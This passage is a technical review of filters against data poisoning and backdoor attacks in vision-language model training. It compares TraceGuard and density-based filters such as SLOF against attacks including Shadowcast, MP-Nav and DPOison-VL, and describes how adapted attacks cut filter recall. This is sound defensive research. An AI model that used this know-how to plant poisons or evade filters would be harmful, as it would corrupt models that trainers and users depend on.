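Those results used CLIP ViT-B/32. Li and colleagues repeated the filtering with four other encoders and left all the settings unchanged:

| Encoder | Shadowcast recall | Clean false positives | MP-Nav recall | Clean false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% | 7.4% | 100% | 4.5% |
| CLIP RN50 | 2% | 5.1% | 0% | 5.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% | 11.3% | 0% | 11.3% |
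| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 49.9% | 100% | 53.3% |
| SigLIP | 100% | 7.4% | 0% | 9.7% |

With two of the encoders, TraceGuard removed a smaller share of the Shadowcast poisons than of the clean pairs. With OpenCLIP, it discarded half of the clean data. SigLIP matched the default on Shadowcast but missed every MP-Nav poison. A defender without labelled poisons couldn't tell which of these encoders to trust. The five encoders did not include ViT-L/14, which LLaVA-1.5 uses.

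This instability probably arises partly because TraceGuard chooses a single group to remove. On MP-Nav with the default encoder, the first selection contained 5% of the poisons and 20.1% of the clean pairs. The refinement step replaced it with a group containing all the poisons and only 4.4% of the clean pairs. A modest change in the features can lead TraceGuard to choose a different group, so recall tends to be either very high or close to zero.

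Detection also depends on the number of poisons, though not in a simple way. In the main comparison, poisons from BadCLIP++, a trigger backdoor, made up about 0.3% of the data, and TraceGuard caught all of them. In a separate experiment with different samples of the data, it caught none at any of the four rates tested below 5%. There is no such test for Shadowcast, which can succeed with 30 to 50 poisons.

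### Datasets with no poisons

Li and colleagues also ran TraceGuard on clean data. It removed 5% of CC3M (a set of web images with captions), 10% of COCO's training set and 5% of its validation set.

They then mixed equal numbers of pairs from those three sets and from CIRR, whose text describes how one picture should differ from another. TraceGuard removed 20% of the mixture, but the losses were very uneven:

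| Source within the mixture | Share removed |
|---|---|
| CC3M | 41.4% |
| CIRR | 25.8% |
| COCO training set | 7.1% |
| COCO validation set | 5.7% |

CC3M lost 5% of its pairs when checked alone and 41% when checked as part of the mixture. Pairs from the two COCO sets may have looked normal because the sets have the same style and together made up half of the data. A trainer who combines several sources could therefore lose much of a legitimate source.

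### Attackers who know the filter

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against attackers who knew exactly how it works, though not on Shadowcast. Three of the seven adapted versions of MP-Nav succeeded about 95% of the time without a filter, but TraceGuard caught every poison and reduced their success rate to 0.7%. The other four lowered TraceGuard's recall to 75–80%, but they succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a filter.

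The defender did worse against Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack that uses a trigger word. One adapted version cut the filter's recall from 100% to 12.7% without weakening the attack. After filtering, it still succeeded 16.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original. Adapting an attack to evade the filter can therefore weaken it greatly or hardly at all, depending on the attack.

### Filters that look for isolated images

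Density-based filters ignore the captions and look for images with unusually distant neighbours. In their study of backdoored CLIP data, Huang and colleagues use a measure called SLOF. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. Then

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

A value well above 1 means the image is more isolated than the images around it. A related measure, DAO, also adjusts for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

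Huang and colleagues first train CLIP on the suspicious data, then compare images in random batches of 1,024. A model that has learned a trigger places the triggered images close together and far from everything else. If one image in 10,000 is poisoned, a batch rarely contains more than one, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours in the batch are distant clean images. As the poisoning rate rises, poisoned images appear among each other's nearest neighbours and look less isolated.

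SLOF had an AUROC of 99.9% for a patch trigger and a ResNet-50 image encoder. Its AUROC was lower when the triggered images already had correct captions, at 97.1% with ResNet-50 and 71.5% with ViT-B/16.

Shadowcast has no trigger for the encoder to learn, and its perturbation moves an image's features towards those of other photographs instead of into an empty region of feature space. Li and colleagues found that the filter from Huang and colleagues removed 50% of the Shadowcast poisons and 5% of the clean pairs. The filter removed poisons at ten times the rate of clean pairs, but the attack's success rate still rose by half a percentage point. This is consistent with the original Shadowcast results, since about 50 of the 100 poisons remained. The filter caught only 10% of the MP-Nav poisons.

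Jian and Yang tested similar filters in October 2026 on their preference-training attack, DPOison-VL. They used two CLIP encoders and two tasks, one in which the model learns to call red cars blue and one in which it learns to call red traffic lights green. The table shows the share of poisons caught by removing 10% of the data.

| Filter | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the $k$-th neighbour | 0.3% | 0.3% |
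| DAO | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| SLOF | 8.5% | 12.9% |
| Random removal | 10% | 10% |

Only SLOF with ViT-L/14 beat random removal, and only slightly. Some results were far below chance, which suggests that the poisons were in crowded regions, as expected for many pictures of blue cars or green traffic lights. Some of the preference pairs may also have used the same image. These perturbations don't aim for a feature collision, so the results are weak evidence of how well the filters would detect one, but they do show that poisons need not be isolated.

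### Perturbation or source

TraceGuard could have succeeded on Shadowcast by finding the poisons as a group of similar pairs from another source, without responding to the perturbation. The clean pairs came from CC-SBU Align, a collection of detailed descriptions of varied scenes. The poisons were photographs from a Google image search, and their captions came from different language models and followed different instructions. The poisons in each Shadowcast task also show one narrow subject.

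Several measurements by Li and colleagues support this objection. Two measures that use only the captions differed sharply between poison and clean pairs, although changing an image's pixels cannot affect them. The density of captions around the median poison differed from the clean median by a full interquartile range, in the opposite direction from the one they associated with poisoning. The most common phrase in a typical poison caption was also much rarer in the dataset than the most common phrase in a typical clean caption. This would happen if the clean captions shared stock phrases that the poison captions lacked.

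MP-Nav's poisons also seem to form a group. Their captions agreed with those of their image neighbours better than clean captions did, by a median of 5.1 interquartile ranges. The dataset had about 20 such poisons, and those neighbours were probably other poisons. The uneven losses in the clean mixture show that TraceGuard can single out a source when no attack is present. Density-based filters have the same weakness, since the birthday-cake images in CC3M ranked as suspicious although no attacker is known to have planted them.

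The encoder results are harder to interpret. Any competent encoder should pick out a group of Biden photographs, so the source explanation doesn't easily account for recalls of 2% and 3%. The perturbation explanation doesn't easily account for SigLIP catching every poison, because SigLIP was trained separately from the CLIP encoder under attack. TraceGuard's final choice can switch between very different groups, so its recall is a poor guide to what each encoder represents. Neighbor Disagreement scores for every encoder would be more informative, but Li and colleagues report them only for the default encoder.

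Li and colleagues' best evidence that the perturbation matters comes from weaker versions of the attack. They scaled down the setting that pulls each poison towards the other concept, to 55% and 20% of its full value, while keeping the number of poisons and the target the same. As the attack grew stronger, TraceGuard's features separated the poisons from the clean pairs more clearly. A difference in source alone would not produce that trend if the captions were the same in all three versions, but Li and colleagues do not say whether they were.

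But the trend doesn't show how much of the separation existed before any perturbation. Suppose Neighbor Disagreement caught 70% of the photographs before perturbation and 90% afterwards. The features would still move steadily with the strength of the attack, but most of the detection would come from the photographs' source. The published figures cover only the full-strength attack, so they can't rule this out.

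As with the consistency score, the missing control is a test that replaces the poisoned images with their unperturbed originals and keeps the same captions. If TraceGuard still removed most of these harmless pairs, it would be detecting their source or subject rather than the perturbation. Jian and Yang ran this comparison for attack success but not for detection. When they tested whether their poisons transferred to other models, attack success never exceeded 0.5% with unperturbed images and ranged from 12.5% to 59% with perturbed ones.

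The answer matters to a trainer even though either kind of filter would have stopped this attack. A filter that detects a foreign source would be much less useful if the poisons came from the same collection as the clean data, as they did in the CIFAR-10 experiments. It would also tend to reject honest contributions on new subjects. A second control could therefore use poison photographs and clean data from one source, all captioned by the same model, and include plenty of ordinary photographs of both Trump and Biden.
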